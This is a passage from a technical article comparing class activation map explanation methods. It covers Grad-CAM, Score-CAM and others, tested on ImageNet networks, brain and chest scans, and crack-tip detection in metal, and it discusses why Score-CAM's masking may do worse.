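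On ResNet-50, where the head is linear and the gradient describes it well, Grad-CAM does slightly better than both. The scores can't be compared between networks, because 30 patches cover 61% of a ResNet-50 map but only 15% of a VGG map.

The searches improved very little on the best existing method. The largest gain in the table, on VGG-16 deletion, is less than 0.006, and that formula was scored on the same images used to select it. Searching for a separate formula for each of the ten classes hardly helped either.

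### Medical scans and cracks in metal

On medical scans, Score-CAM does no better than gradient methods at finding what a doctor marked, and often does worse. In an early example, *ACAT* (Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on brain scans of stroke patients, counting a hit if the map's brightest pixel lay in the correct one of six brain regions. Score-CAM scored 9.90%, Grad-CAM 11.67% and Grad-CAM++ 11.78%. The standard errors were about one point, so all three methods did about equally badly.

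A plain map of the gradient at every pixel scored 61.29% in the same study, so noisy gradients can't have been the main problem. The class activation maps shared another problem, probably that a late layer is too coarse for a small lesion, which replacing the gradients with forward passes didn't fix.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 2,913 chest X-rays of COVID patients, with the infected areas outlined. One of their measures is the share of the map's strongest pixels that fall inside the outline, using only as many pixels as the outline contains, so a broad map gets no advantage. The other is the pointing game with an outline instead of a box.

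| Measure (higher is better) | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Best formula found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest pixels inside the outline | 18.6% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| Share of the map inside the outline | 15.7% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 15.2% | 16.1% |

Score-CAM is last on both measures, while Ablation-CAM is level with Grad-CAM, so the weakness isn't common to all gradient-free weights. It may come from masking the image. A graded mask changes the contrast of an X-ray, and contrast helps distinguish infected tissue from healthy tissue. The formula that scores best on the second measure raises Grad-CAM's weights to the fifth power, so a few channels make up nearly the whole map.

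All the percentages are low, possibly because the network relies on parts of the image outside the outlined area. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues point out that such measures assume the network bases its decision on that area.

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on 4,834 brain scans with three types of tumour. They turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping only its strongest values, and the Grad-CAM++ outlines overlapped best with the real tumours. Their networks had learned to outline tumours as well as classify them, so it is more reasonable to expect the evidence to lie on the tumour than it would be with ordinary classifiers, which don't get this training.

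The clearest defeat for gradient-free methods comes from engineering. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, studied a network that finds the tip of a crack in a metal sheet. Its input is a record of how far each point of the surface has moved under load, and its output marks the pixels where the tip is. They replaced the class score with the average output over all pixels and compared gradient methods with Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM on four criteria:

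- **Correctness:** how quickly the predicted tip is lost as noise covers the map's strongest pixels.
- **Completeness:** how well the prediction recovers when those pixels return.
- **Compactness:** how few pixels are enough to recover most of it.
- **Continuity:** how similar the maps are for consecutive measurements of a growing crack.

The gradient methods did significantly better on the first three and about equally well on continuity. Talies and colleagues conclude that Score-CAM appears unsuitable for this network and task. Their comparison, shown as a bar chart, covers a single trained network, and they warn that the ranking could change with the network, task or data.

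Score-CAM may struggle here for two reasons. The network uses a leaky ReLU, which lets some negative values through, so rescaling an activation map can leave areas with no response partly visible. Masking also does more than hide part of the input, as it would in a photograph. It changes how far the metal appears to have moved, and the edge of the mask adds a change in displacement that the load never caused. The network detects cracks from such changes, so the mask itself may affect the score as much as the metal does.
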